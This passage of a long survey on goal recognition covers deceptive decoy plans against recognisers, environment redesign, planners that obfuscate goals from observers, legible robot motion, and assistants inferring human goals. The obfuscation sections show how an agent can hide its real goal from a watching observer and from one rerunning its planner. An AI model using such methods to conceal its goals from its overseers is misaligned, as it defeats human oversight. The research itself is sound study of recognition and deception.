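| CLERNet | 50.3 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 18.6 | 19.6 |

Even with honest plans, the recognisers were right only about half the time, because the first few actions often fit several goals. The landmark attack impaired recognition far more than the centroid attack. It also reduced convergence from 41.7% to 6.0% for ORL and from 46.5% to 11.8% for CLERNet, so the recognisers usually settled on the right goal only near the end of the plan.

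Some of this damage is unavoidable, because the evidence favours the decoy while the actor is carrying out an optimal plan for it. On the grid's decoy route, even an observer that reacted as soon as the actor walked away from D would be right for only the last ten of the 25 steps.

The correction that Serina and colleagues propose tries to notice that moment. After each action, it calculates for every candidate goal

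f = steps taken so far + estimated distance still to go.

If the actor is heading efficiently for a goal, f stays level, because each step adds 1 to the first term and takes 1 from the second. If the actor is moving away, f rises. The program fits a straight line to the most recent values of f and uses its slope, a, to reduce the recogniser's score for that goal:

corrected score = original score × (1 − arctan(a) / (π/2)).

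The program treats a negative slope as 0, so it never raises a score.

On the decoy route, f for D stays at 15 until the actor reaches D, then rises to 17 after one step back towards R and to 19 after two. With this slope of 2, the correction multiplies D's score by about 0.30. The value of f for R stays at 25, so R's score is unchanged. Unlike the cost-difference formula, the slope of f reflects how the actor has been moving, so the correction can lower D's score as soon as the actor leaves the decoy.

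But the correction can't expose the decoy until the actor has left it. Before then it can do harm, because each step to the right raises f for R by 2 and so lowers the real goal's score. This may be why the correction recovered so little. ORL gained five percentage points under each attack, while CLERNet gained one or two, and CLERNet's convergence under the centroid attack fell from 31.6% to 30.4%.

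The results also varied between domains. In Depots, the correction raised ORL's score under the centroid attack from 31.2% to 40.0%, not far below its 45.3% on honest plans. In Logistics it was useless or slightly harmful, with ORL falling from 8.4% to 7.9% under the landmark attack and CLERNet from 36.2% to 35.1% under the centroid attack. Serina and colleagues do not explain the failure. It may be that an actor leaving a decoy in Logistics spends many actions moving empty trucks and planes. These moves don't undo any deliveries, so f for the decoy rises more slowly than when an actor takes apart a tower.

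It is also unclear how much the correction worsens predictions when the actor is honest. The reported scores for honest plans are the same to the decimal with and without it in every domain, which would be surprising if the program had rescaled all of those predictions.

Serina and colleagues also tested recognition when the actor is honest but an intruder inserts, deletes or replaces actions in the record that the recogniser receives, with a probability of 10% to 20% after each action. Replacing actions did the most harm, but it lowered ORL's score only from 43.6% to 36.5% and CLERNet's from 50.3% to 44.7%. Their defence removes an action if few of its preconditions held at the time and few of its effects were needed later. This raised scores by about one point when the intruder had inserted actions, but lowered them slightly when the intruder had deleted some. Both recognisers therefore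 performed much better on tampered records of honest plans than on accurate records of deceptive plans.

### Test plans that all come from similar planners

These scores also depend on which plans the researchers used for testing. Many datasets in this field derive from one that Ramírez and Geffner built, in which a planner produced the observed behaviour. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes recognisers look better than they are, because a real actor could reach the same goal by a different plan. They used a planner to generate five different plans for each goal, then counted how many of the five a landmark-based recogniser matched to the correct goal. In one block-stacking example with half the actions hidden, it identified the correct tower from only one of the five.

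The full results depended heavily on how many of the actions the recogniser observed. When it observed a tenth of them, its *positive predictive value* (the share of its chosen goals that were correct) was 57% if one success in five plans was enough to count, but 13% if it had to succeed on all five. When it observed every action, the stricter criterion lowered the value only from 95% to 93%.

Some of the larger drop would occur even without bias. A recogniser with an independent 80% chance of being right about each plan would get all five right only about a third of the time, even if no plan was harder than another. However, Abdelwahed and colleagues show that when many actions are missing, a recogniser's success with one plan for a goal is a poor predictor of its success with another.

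This problem could still affect the recognisers in the deception tests, even though they saw every action, because an online recogniser gives its first answers after seeing only a small part of the plan, and those answers count towards its score. ORL uses landmarks in much the same way as the recogniser that Abdelwahed and colleagues tested. CLERNet learned from example plans, so it may also have learned patterns specific to the planner that made them. Both could therefore do worse on honest actors who plan differently.

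Planner bias is a less likely explanation for the fall from 43.6% to 11.1% under the landmark attack, since each deceptive plan joins two ordinary ones. The attack may be milder than it could be, because a deceiver that knew which plans the recogniser handled badly could choose an unusual way of reaching or leaving the decoy. Abdelwahed and colleagues did not test deceptive plans, so the size of this effect is unknown.

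### Redesigning the environment

The observer can change the environment before anyone acts in it, instead of improving the recogniser. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, introduced a measure for this called *worst-case distinctiveness*. It is the largest number of steps an actor can take from the start while still following optimal paths to at least two goals. On the grid it is 10, because the actor can walk up the middle column to (5,10) before it has to turn.

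Now suppose the observer puts a barrier just above the start, blocking the step from (5,0) to (5,1). An actor on an optimal path must then go left first to reach R, or right first to reach D. Worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0, and the barrier doesn't lengthen an honest actor's path, because both goals are still 15 steps away. Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport where a similar barrier makes passengers for domestic and international flights separate at their first step.

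To calculate worst-case distinctiveness for a pair of goals, their program plans for two imaginary actors who start together and pursue one goal each. The actors get a small discount on every action they take together, so the optimal joint plan keeps them together as long as possible. The total discount must be worth less than one step, or they would make a detour to stay together. The worst-case distinctiveness is the number of actions they take before they separate.

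The program then looks for actions to block on the longest shared path, since blocking any others would leave that path open. It also rejects any change that lengthens the shortest path to a goal. In tests with a 30-minute limit, it found an improvement in 47% of the problems in one grid domain but only 9% of block-stacking problems.

Redesigning an environment can make goals harder to recognise as well as easier. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) describes a small grid on which removing one action makes every optimal actor reveal its goal at the first step. Removing four different actions instead forces every optimal actor to take four steps before revealing anything. Whoever controls an environment can therefore redesign it to protect people's privacy or to monitor them.

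People, however, do not always take optimal paths. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) had 200 people navigate small grids. A model that assumed shortest paths predicted 71% of their moves, while a neural network trained on human moves predicted 84%. When they used the network to redesign 30 grids, the goals of a second group of 200 people were easier to infer on those grids than on the originals or on grids redesigned for optimal actors, although these participants had no reason to hide where they were going.

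A deceptive actor may take a longer path, and two spare steps are enough to make the barrier on the grid ineffective. The actor goes right, up and then left to (5,1), just above the barrier, then follows the middle column to (5,10). It has then taken 12 steps and is five steps from either goal. For an observer who allows for two spare steps, worst-case distinctiveness is 12 with or without the barrier. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) report the same effect for their airport in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*. With two spare steps, worst-case distinctiveness there is 6 and the single barrier does not reduce it, but three barriers reduce it to 0. In their 2020 survey, *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas note that a passenger with four spare steps could even walk to the wrong gates first. Preventing this would require a longer barrier.

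The barrier may help a deceiver if the observer trusts it too much. Without the barrier, honest actors often leave the observer in doubt, so it has to keep watching. With the barrier, the first step reveals the goal of every honest actor who takes an optimal path, and the observer may start acting on that step alone. An actor bound for R can then step right, walk up the next column and turn left at the top. This takes 17 steps, and for the first 11 of them an observer that assumes optimal paths is certain the goal is D. The actor could take the same route without the barrier, but the observer would have less reason to commit so early. The barrier removes the route up the middle, which hid the goal without adding any steps, but an actor who takes two extra steps can now make the observer certain of the wrong goal instead of leaving it in doubt.

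The observer can plan for this by assuming a limit on how many extra steps the actor will take. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, found that worst-case distinctiveness rose steadily as they raised this limit. With up to four extra steps and up to four blocked actions, redesign still reduced the measure in 42% of grid-navigation problems and 35% of block-stacking problems. In Logistics, where they allowed only two of each, it did so in 87%. The limit is hard to choose because a deceiver has no reason to reveal how many extra steps it can take. Other researchers treat the redesign as a game in which the actor responds to the observer's changes.

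In *Optimizing a Model-Agnostic Measure of Graph Counterdeceptiveness via Reattachment*, Dey, Ruggerio and colleagues (2023) make no assumption about which route the actor prefers. They design a road network within a construction budget and consider the actor's target certain only when the actor can no longer reach any other. In their version, the last deceptive point is therefore the last place from which the actor can still reach another target. The distance from there to the target is the observer's warning, and they try to make the shortest such distance as long as possible.

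They prove that some best network is always a tree, with exactly one route from the start to each target. Finding the best tree is computationally intractable in general, so they start with a simple one and repeatedly reattach the branch that gives the least warning. On random grids and a model of an airport, this produced up to 40 times as much warning distance as the best starting tree. The guarantee holds against any deceptive actor, but only if the actor can't turn back. On a network of two-way roads, an actor could walk almost to one target and then head for another, so the observer would need one-way roads or gates that close behind the actor.

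## One planner that can reveal a goal or conceal it

The recognisers in the deception tests received every action the actor took, but many observers see much less. For example, an informant at a port may report that a crane loaded a crate, but not which crate. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) presents a planner that exploits these gaps. It can hide the actor's goal from an adversary or make it clear to a partner, using almost the same search for both.

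### What the observer senses and believes

The planner needs a *sensor model*, which specifies the one observation the observer receives for each combination of an action and the state it leads to. Many combinations can share the same observation. The observer knows the sensor model, the available actions and the candidate goals, but not which goal is real.

The observer forms a *belief* from the observations, which in this method is a set of possible states without probabilities. The observer updates the belief by applying every possible action to each state in the set and keeping the resulting states that fit the new observation. A candidate goal remains possible as long as at least one state in the set satisfies it.

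A plan that achieves the real goal is *k-ambiguous* if it leaves at least k candidate goals possible at the end, and *j-legible* if it leaves at most j. The observer's belief always includes the actual state, so the real goal remains possible, and a 1-legible plan identifies it.

On the grid, deception ended no later than when the observer saw the actor stop at R. Here the ambiguity can remain after the plan ends, because the observer may never learn which of the possible states is the actual one.

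### The same port under two requirements

Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a port that must load a sensitive red crate onto a ship and take in new cargo. A small version with three candidate goals shows how much the order matters.

At first the port holds only the red crate. A delivery will bring a blue crate and a green one. The ship has room for one crate, and the crane can't unload a crate once it is on the ship. Each candidate goal is to take in the delivery and have a particular crate (red, blue or green) on the ship. The real goal is red. The observer knows what the port holds and what the delivery will bring, but its sensors register only "loading" and "delivery".

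| Plan | Observations | Belief after the first action | Belief after the second action | Goals still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load red, then take in the delivery | loading, delivery | Red is on the ship | Red is on the ship, blue and green are in port | 1 |
| Take in the delivery, then load red | delivery, loading | All three crates are in port | Red, blue or green is on the ship | 3 |

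If loading comes first, the crate must be red, because the port held no other. If the delivery comes first, the crate could be any of the three. The two plans contain the same actions, have the same cost and end in the same state. A planner that has to leave at most one goal possible must put loading first, and one that has to leave at least three possible must put the delivery first.

The real goal limits what the actor can reveal. If that goal were blue, every plan would have to start with the delivery, so no 1-legible plan would exist.

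### How the search works

The planner searches forward from the initial state, tracking both the actual state and the observer's belief. For each available action, it computes the next state, looks up the observation and updates the belief. It then continues from whichever result looks most promising.

To judge this, it uses h, a standard estimate of the distance to a goal. For obfuscation, the planner tries to minimise

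h(actual state, target goal) + h(belief, k − 1 other goals),

where the second term is the estimate for whichever of those goals is furthest away. For legibility with n candidate goals, it tries to minimise

h(actual state, real goal) + h(belief, j − 1 permitted goals) − h(belief, n − j remaining goals).

The minus sign steers the search away from beliefs that are close to the goals the observer should rule out. The search stops when a plan achieves its goal and leaves the required number of goals possible.

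In the port example, both plans end in the same state, but an ordinary search keeps only one path to each state. If it tried loading first, it would discard the other order as a duplicate and miss the ambiguous plan. So when a search fails, the planner starts another round with a stricter test for duplicates. The first round compares only the actual states, the second adds one more state from each belief, and so on. With enough rounds, the planner finds a solution if one exists.

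Obfuscation needs a further step because the adversary may have the same program and could run it for each candidate goal to see which run produces the observations it received. To prevent this, the planner selects k goals, including the real one, and picks one of them at random as its target. It plans for the target but keeps only the resulting sequence of observations. Then it looks for a plan that achieves the real goal and produces the same sequence. At the port, it might plan for the green crate, obtain "delivery, loading", and load the red crate instead.

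An adversary that reruns the program can discover at most the target, so Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that its probability of identifying the real goal is no more than 1/k. This claim is stronger than the one in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), where obfuscation works only on an observer that doesn't know it may be tricked.

The 1/k limit holds only if the observer initially considers the goals equally likely, and only for a single occasion. If the actor pursues the same goal again with newly chosen decoys, the real goal may be the only one that was possible both times.

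### Complexity and tests

Deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. Kulkarni and colleagues prove this by showing that the problem is at least as hard as planning for an agent that can't sense anything. Both problems require reasoning about sets of states, and just ten true-or-false facts allow 1,024 states and 2^1024 sets of them.

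The tests used 50 random problems in each of three domains, with five candidate goals per problem. The observer learned only the type of each action, for example that the actor had stacked a block but not which one. An obfuscated plan had to leave at least three goals possible. A legible plan had to rule out at least one of the three goals the planner considered.

| Domain | Optimal plan | Obfuscated plan | Legible plan |
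| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 9.6 actions, 1 second | 12.3 actions, 197 seconds | 12.4 actions, 214 seconds |
| Logistics | 23.7 actions, 8 seconds | 28.6 actions, 206 seconds | 27.3 actions, 248 seconds |
| Driverlog | 11.2 actions, 2 seconds | 14.3 actions, 145 seconds | 13.5 actions, 186 seconds |

The plans were only 15% to 29% longer than optimal ones, but the planner took minutes to find them. The averages exclude the 25 of 150 problems on which it reached the 20-minute limit. When obfuscating, the planner spent 22% to 38% of its time protecting against an adversary with the same program. The legibility requirement was mild, since a partner might still have to guess between two goals.

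The planner can also hide or reveal the steps of a plan when the observer already knows the goal. It hides them by finding observations that fit several very different plans, and reveals them by finding observations that fit several similar plans.

### Legible motion and transparent planning

Roboticists were already working on how to reveal a goal. In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished legible motion, which lets an observer infer the goal early, from predictable motion, which is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. A straight path is predictable but ambiguous, while a path that curves away from the other object is longer but more legible.

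A common measure of legibility is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives the real goal over the course of the path:

legibility = Σ w(t) × Pr(real goal | path up to t) / Σ w(t),

where the weight w(t) falls over time, so that early clues count most. The probability comes from the same cost difference that Masters and Sardina used. On the grid, with weights falling from 15 at the start to 1 just before the goal, an actor that walks left and then up scores 0.92. One that walks up the middle column and then left scores 0.54. Both routes take 15 steps.

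Under Kulkarni and colleagues' definition, these two routes are equally legible if the observer can see the actor's position, because both end at R and the definition counts goals only at the end. Their method assumes that the observer receives the observations after the actor has finished. This assumption is odd given an example in an earlier version of the paper, by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in which a robot building a chair rather than a table starts with the seat, because both have legs. Starting with the seat helps a partner who is watching, but makes no difference to one who reads the record afterwards. For the same reason, the obfuscation is better for hiding something that still matters later, such as a ship's cargo, than for protecting a convoy from an ambush on the way.

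*Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea of legible motion to general planning tasks a year before the 2019 paper. It begins with two people walking towards each other in a corridor. If one moves to the right early, the other knows on which side to pass. The planner can use any kind of action to signal its goal in this way, and may delay its own task to do so. In one example, a robot has to spell "BASH" with lettered blocks, and the observer thinks the word might be "HABS". The best first move is the same for both words, so the robot builds "ASH" instead. It can then take the A off and put it back to repeat the signal.

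To choose such actions, the planner has to predict how a particular recogniser will react. MacNally and colleagues designed theirs to predict Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 recogniser, and counted how many actions it took to make the real goal stand out. With that recogniser and Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 one, it needed on average 37% to 85% as many actions as an ordinary planner, depending on the domain. With a recogniser that counts landmarks, it needed about as many as the ordinary planner in five domains and 1.3 to 1.9 times as many in the other four. Repeating a signal makes the goal stand out to a recogniser that calculates costs, but it delays reaching the landmarks that the other kind counts.

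Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this problem because their belief rules out only what is impossible. A 1-legible plan will convince any observer that has the assumed sensors and reasons correctly, whether from costs or landmarks. But a goal also stays in the belief however absurd the plan for it would be. A partner who expects sensible behaviour may therefore recognise a goal well before the plan counts as legible under this method.

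*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) has since tested the corridor case in an experiment. In it, 45 people walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came the other way. The experiment measured how long before their closest point the robot and the walker had settled on a comfortable passing distance. When the robot's motion signalled the side on which it would pass, they settled on it 1.2 to 1.6 seconds before, depending on the version. The time fell to 0.3 seconds when the robot signalled nothing, and to 0.1 seconds when it signalled which end of the hallway it was heading for.

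The destination was already obvious, and knowing it didn't help people work out how to get past the robot. A legible planner therefore needs candidate goals that matter to the observer. Some of the benefit may have come from courtesy, because two of the three side-signalling versions adapted to the walker's own choice of side, but the third picked a side at random and still reached 1.2 seconds. In a second study, 45 other people answered questions on a phone as they walked. They also settled on a passing distance earlier when the robot signalled a side, although they didn't rate the robot any better.

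### A friend and an adversary watching together

Sometimes an actor wants to inform one observer and mislead another at the same time, like a footballer who feints past a defender while signalling to a teammate. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) extended their planner to this case in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*.

In the example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Factories A and B have two packages each, so there are six possible pairs. The adversary sees only that the truck is loading packages. The friend has a barcode database and can tell which factory each package comes from. If the truck takes both packages from A, the friend knows which pair it has, while the adversary still considers all six possible. If it takes one from each factory, the friend is left with four possibilities.

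Kulkarni and colleagues measure success by the *goal difference*,

(goals possible for the adversary − goals possible for the friend) / (n − 1),

which has a maximum of 1. It is 1 for the first plan and 0.4 for the second. These plans deliver different packages, however, so the truck has a choice only if any two packages will do.

The method works only if the two observers differ. An observer's new belief depends only on its old belief and the observation it receives. If the friend and the adversary start with the same belief and have the same sensors, their beliefs remain identical whatever the actor does, and the goal difference is always 0. A difference in prior knowledge can be enough even when the sensors are the same, although Kulkarni and colleagues say there is nothing to balance in that case. Suppose customs has sealed the blue and green crates at the port, and only the friend knows.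 If the port takes in the delivery and then loads a crate, the friend can tell that the crate is red, while the adversary still considers all three colors possible.

They tried two ways of finding plans. The first was an integer program, which encodes the problem in yes-or-no variables and uses a general-purpose solver to find the plan of a given length with the greatest goal difference. The second was the 2019 search, tracking two beliefs, which accepts any plan that leaves the adversary with at least k possible goals and the friend with at most j. In three small domains with 30 problems each, the integer program achieved the greatest goal difference, while the search was faster and found shorter plans. A planner that ignored both observers was the fastest but had the lowest goal difference.

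The integer program couldn't handle Blocksworld, Logistics or Driverlog, probably because it needs a variable for every state at every step. The search achieved average goal differences of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36 in these domains. With five candidate goals, the adversary was left with only about 1 to 1.4 more goals than the friend. That was still better than planning for either observer alone. Kulkarni and colleagues again claim that the adversary's chance of identifying the goal is at most 1/k. But this search plans directly for the real goal, without the random target, so an adversary that reran the program might do better.

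Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, studied the same conflict in robot motion. Each of their observers sees only part of the area, and the robot knows which part. Their program starts with a straight path and bends it to raise the legibility score for friends and lower the score for adversaries. The robot can head for a decoy while an adversary can see it, or stay out of the adversary's view. The table shows the scores in two of their examples.

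| What the observers see | Path | Legibility to the friend | Legibility to the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partly different areas | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Partly different areas | Towards a decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| Partly different areas | Out of the adversary's view | 0.540 | 0 |
| The adversary's area lies inside the friend's | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| The adversary's area lies inside the friend's | Towards a decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

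The robot could reveal its goal to one observer and mislead the other when they saw partly different areas. But when the friend saw everything the adversary saw, misleading the adversary misled the friend almost as much. The program weighted the adversary four times as heavily as the friend in that example, so it still produced a misleading path. The score of 0 overstates the benefit of staying out of view, because an observer that sees nothing can still guess. These are single examples with simulated observers in an open area without obstacles.

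### When the actor is wrong about the sensors

Kulkarni and colleagues don't have to assume a particular recogniser, but they must know what sensors the observer has, which an adversary is unlikely to disclose. If the informant at the port can see colours after all, the obfuscated plan reveals the red crate as soon as the crane lifts it. A wrong assumption about what a friend can see can also make a plan less legible. Yammanuru and colleagues took the path that would be most legible to an observer with a full view and tested it on a friend who saw only part of the area. It scored 0.333, worse than the straight path's 0.440, because it avoided the area the friend could see. A path planned for the friend's actual view scored 0.452.

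Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, show how much the value of a legible plan depends on what the observer perceives. Their program generates up to 200 plans for the real goal and picks the one that would be clearest to a cost-based observer. In Logistics, this plan was 3.1 times as legible as the optimal plan if the observer perceived everything, but only 1.15 times as legible if the observer missed 80% of the actions and their details. In a computer intrusion detection domain, the ratio rose slightly instead, from 1.0 to 1.16. With full perception, the clearest plans in Logistics were also about three times as long as optimal ones, so an actor that overestimates its partner's perception could waste a lot of effort.

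An actor that is unsure of the observer model can learn it from data, as *SLOT-V* (2022) proposes for robot arms. It can also plan for the less favourable case by overestimating its adversary's sensors and underestimating its friend's, at the risk of finding no plan. This works because a sensor that distinguishes everything another does and more never leaves more states possible than the duller one. A plan that is k-ambiguous to an adversary with sharp sensors is therefore also k-ambiguous if those sensors turn out to be duller, and a plan that is legible to a friend with dull sensors remains legible if the friend sees more. When both are watching, this caution reduces the assumed difference between them, and once that difference is gone the actor can no longer inform one without informing the other.

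## Helping a person whose goal must be inferred

An observer that recognises a goal can also help the actor achieve it. Here the actor is a person and the observer is a robot or a program. The person usually makes no special effort to be understood. If the observer acts early, it may help with the wrong thing, but if it waits until the goal is clear, the person may already have done most of the work.

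In *Integration of Planning with Recognition for Responsive Interaction Using Classical Planners*, Freedman and Zilberstein (2017) pointed out that most recognition methods need a long sequence of actions, and by then it may be too late to respond. They proposed running recognition and planning together so that each can use the other's unfinished results, and showed that an ordinary classical planner can solve the combined problem.

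### Helping with what the likely goals share

Freedman, Fung and colleagues (2019), in *Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction*, used this idea in a program that plays a block-stacking game with a person. The two take turns moving lettered blocks, and the person tries to spell one of several words. The program works in a loop:

1. It calculates the probability of each word from the moves so far, using Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method.
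2. For each fact that a finished word requires, such as T standing on H, it adds up the probabilities of the words that require it. If the total reaches a threshold, the fact is a *necessity*. The necessities together become the program's temporary goal.
3. It plans for that goal, assigning some moves to itself and some to the person, and makes its own next move.
4. If the person's next move matches the plan, the program continues with it. Otherwise it returns to the first step.

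Suppose "mother" has a probability of 0.45 and "father" 0.35, and the other words share no arrangement of blocks with them. With a threshold of 0.7, the facts that make up "ther" are necessities because the probabilities of the two words add up to 0.8, so the program helps to build that stack. With a threshold of 0.9, no fact qualifies and the program does nothing. With a threshold of 0.3, the program tries to put both O and A directly on T, but only one block fits there, so it finds no plan and does nothing.

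### When it pays to commit to one goal

Sometimes the most useful help suits only one goal. Imagine that a person is making either pasta or a salad, and a robot has time for one job. Washing tomatoes would save the person three minutes with either dish. Putting water on to boil would save six minutes if the dish is pasta, but if it is a salad, the person would lose two minutes clearing the stove. If p is the probability of pasta, boiling water saves on average

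6p − 2(1 − p) = 8p − 2 minutes.

This is better than doing nothing if p is above 0.25, but better than washing the tomatoes only if p is above 0.625.

If the two dishes are equally likely at first, the robot should wash the tomatoes. Suppose the person takes out a pot before the robot starts. This is one step towards pasta and makes no difference to the salad, so the cost difference is −1 for pasta and 0 for the salad. With β = 1, p rises to 0.73 and the robot should boil water, but with β = 0.5, p rises only to 0.62 and the robot should still wash the tomatoes. The best help therefore depends on how efficient the robot assumes the person is.

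It also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If clearing the stove took ten minutes, p would have to be above 0.81. The necessities method doesn't account for this, because it applies the same threshold to every fact.

### Combining actions with an ambiguous request

People rarely say in full what they want. Someone may ask for "the red key" when there are three, and expect the listener to work out which one. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that uses what the person has been doing to interpret such requests. The method is called CLIPS, short for cooperative language-guided inverse plan search.

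One test domain is a grid with four coloured gems, often behind locked doors that open only with a key of the same colour. The person wants one of the gems, and the assistant can fetch keys and unlock doors.

CLIPS models the person as someone who plans for both partners. For each gem, a planner works out what the person and the assistant would do if they cooperated efficiently. As in the cost-difference formula, an action is less likely the more it would add to the cost of reaching the gem. The model treats a request as a short summary of the joint plan. It selects a few important actions, such as the assistant handing over a particular key, and a language model estimates how likely a person is to describe them in the words the assistant heard.

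In simplified form, the posterior is

Pr(goal | actions, request) ∝ Pr(goal) × Pr(actions | goal) × Pr(request | goal).

For example, the person's walk might suit the yellow and blue gems, while the request suits the yellow and red ones. With equal priors and these made-up likelihoods, the result is:

| Gem | Likelihood of the actions | Likelihood of the request | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
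| Yellow | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Blue | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Either clue alone would leave two gems tied at 0.4.

The assistant must not treat its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. Suppose the person wants one of several gems and the assistant has been standing still. If the assistant assumes that its standing still was part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person wants a gem they can reach without help.

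To choose an action, CLIPS estimates the cost of reaching each gem after that action, weights each cost by the probability that the person wants that gem, and picks the action with the lowest total. This is the same calculation as in the kitchen example, applied to a longer plan. In one problem, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. One leads to both the blue and green gems, so CLIPS unlocks it without determining which gem the person wants. In another, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, so CLIPS picks up both.

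Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gem problems and 25 problems in a simulated home. They compared it with versions that used only words or only actions, with an assistant that took requests literally, and with GPT-4V, an early language model that could interpret images. They also had 100 people judge the gem problems, which gave these results:

| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of the best help identified | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
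| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 85% | |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 |
| Literal assistant | | 54% | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 37% | |

With four gems, guessing would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the actions alone revealed very little. This is partly because the researchers chose problems to vary how much the actions and the words revealed. CLIPS also made similar judgements to people. Its goal probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with the average human ratings, while the median correlation for individual raters was 0.85.

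The GPT-4V result is now mainly of historical interest. The model received the rules and a single image, with no worked examples, and its score is little evidence of how later models would perform. A more important limitation is that CLIPS helped only a simulated person, who followed the joint plan. CLIPS also fixed its probabilities before it started helping, so it never had to recover from a wrong guess.

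### Asking the person

CLIPS also can't ask questions, although a question is often the simplest way to learn a goal. In the kitchen, a robot that knew the answer would save six minutes if the dish was pasta and three if it was a salad. When p is 0.5, it would save 4.5 minutes on average, compared with three if it washed the tomatoes without asking. The question is therefore worth asking if it takes less than 1.5 minutes of the person's time. The answer saves the most extra time, almost 1.9 minutes, when p is at the threshold of 0.625, and only 15 seconds when p is 0.95.

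*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a cooking assistant that decides when to ask the person a question. A language model proposes dishes that fit what the person has said and done, and drops them when they no longer fit, so BALI doesn't need a list of candidate goals in advance.

BALI asks a question when its uncertainty, measured by entropy, exceeds the penalty for interrupting. This penalty is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. BALI chooses a question by estimating how much the possible answers would reduce its uncertainty. "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the person might be making either oatmeal or a parfait.

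In 967 simulated interactions, the person made one of 30 recipes that the assistant didn't know in advance. GOOD, one of the methods compared, infers open-ended goals from dialogue alone.

| Assistant | True dish ranked first | True dish in top three | Extra steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small language model | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
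| BALI, no questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

When BALI asked no questions, it ranked the true dish first only slightly more often than GOOD did, but it caused far fewer extra steps. This is probably because it scores each action by how well it suits all the plausible dishes, much as the block-stacking program looks for necessities. Most of the improvement in identifying the dish came from BALI's questions, which averaged about two per meal.

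BALI's rule for asking depends on how uncertain BALI is, but not on whether an answer would change its next action. If the person is certainly making pasta and only the sauce is in doubt, the robot can put the water on and ask later, but BALI might interrupt straight away.

There is little evidence from real kitchens. Ghose and colleagues ran three trials with members of their own research group. BALI took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step, and in one trial it started blending a smoothie before it had fetched all the ingredients.

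### Moving to get a better view

An observer can also learn more by changing what it sees. Amato and Baisero (2019) argued in *Active Goal Recognition* that earlier methods assumed passive observation, and they formulated a problem in which the observer's actions affect what it learns about the goal.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an observer that can place one monitor on a map with two possible goals, R and D. A cell that the actor will cross on the way to either goal is a poor choice, because an alarm there would not distinguish between them. Suppose instead that the actor would cross a cell with probability 0.8 if its goal were R and 0.1 if its goal were D. With equal priors, an alarm raises the probability of R from 0.5 to 0.89. Silence is also useful evidence, because it lowers the probability of R to 0.18.

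The observer keeps a probability for every combination of goal and actor position. At each step, it predicts where an actor pursuing each goal would go, then corrects the prediction using what it sees or fails to see. It chooses its own movements by simulating possible futures and favouring those in which one goal becomes much more probable than the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on grids with obstacles and three candidate goals. The observer could see only a small area in front of it. The actor had private preferences about routes, so its path could look inefficient. The table shows how often the observer gave the true goal a probability above 0.5 by the end.

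| Observer | Small grid, actor near | Small grid, actor far | Large grid, actor near | Large grid, actor far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves at random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for the actor, then follows it | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Heads for the actor's likeliest position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Plans ahead | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The first two observers used a cost-based recogniser that gained no information while the actor was out of sight. The other two used the joint probabilities, which also gave better results when both methods received the same observations. Planning ahead added little and did badly when the actor started far away on a large grid. In those cases, the planner searched only about four steps ahead, usually too few to find the actor in any of its simulations.

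Zhang and colleagues assume that the actor takes no notice of the observer. This may be true when the observer is a drone at high altitude, but a person in a kitchen would notice a robot following them around. Their observer also seeks certainty for its own sake, whereas a helper needs only enough information to choose the right help.

### Wrong guesses

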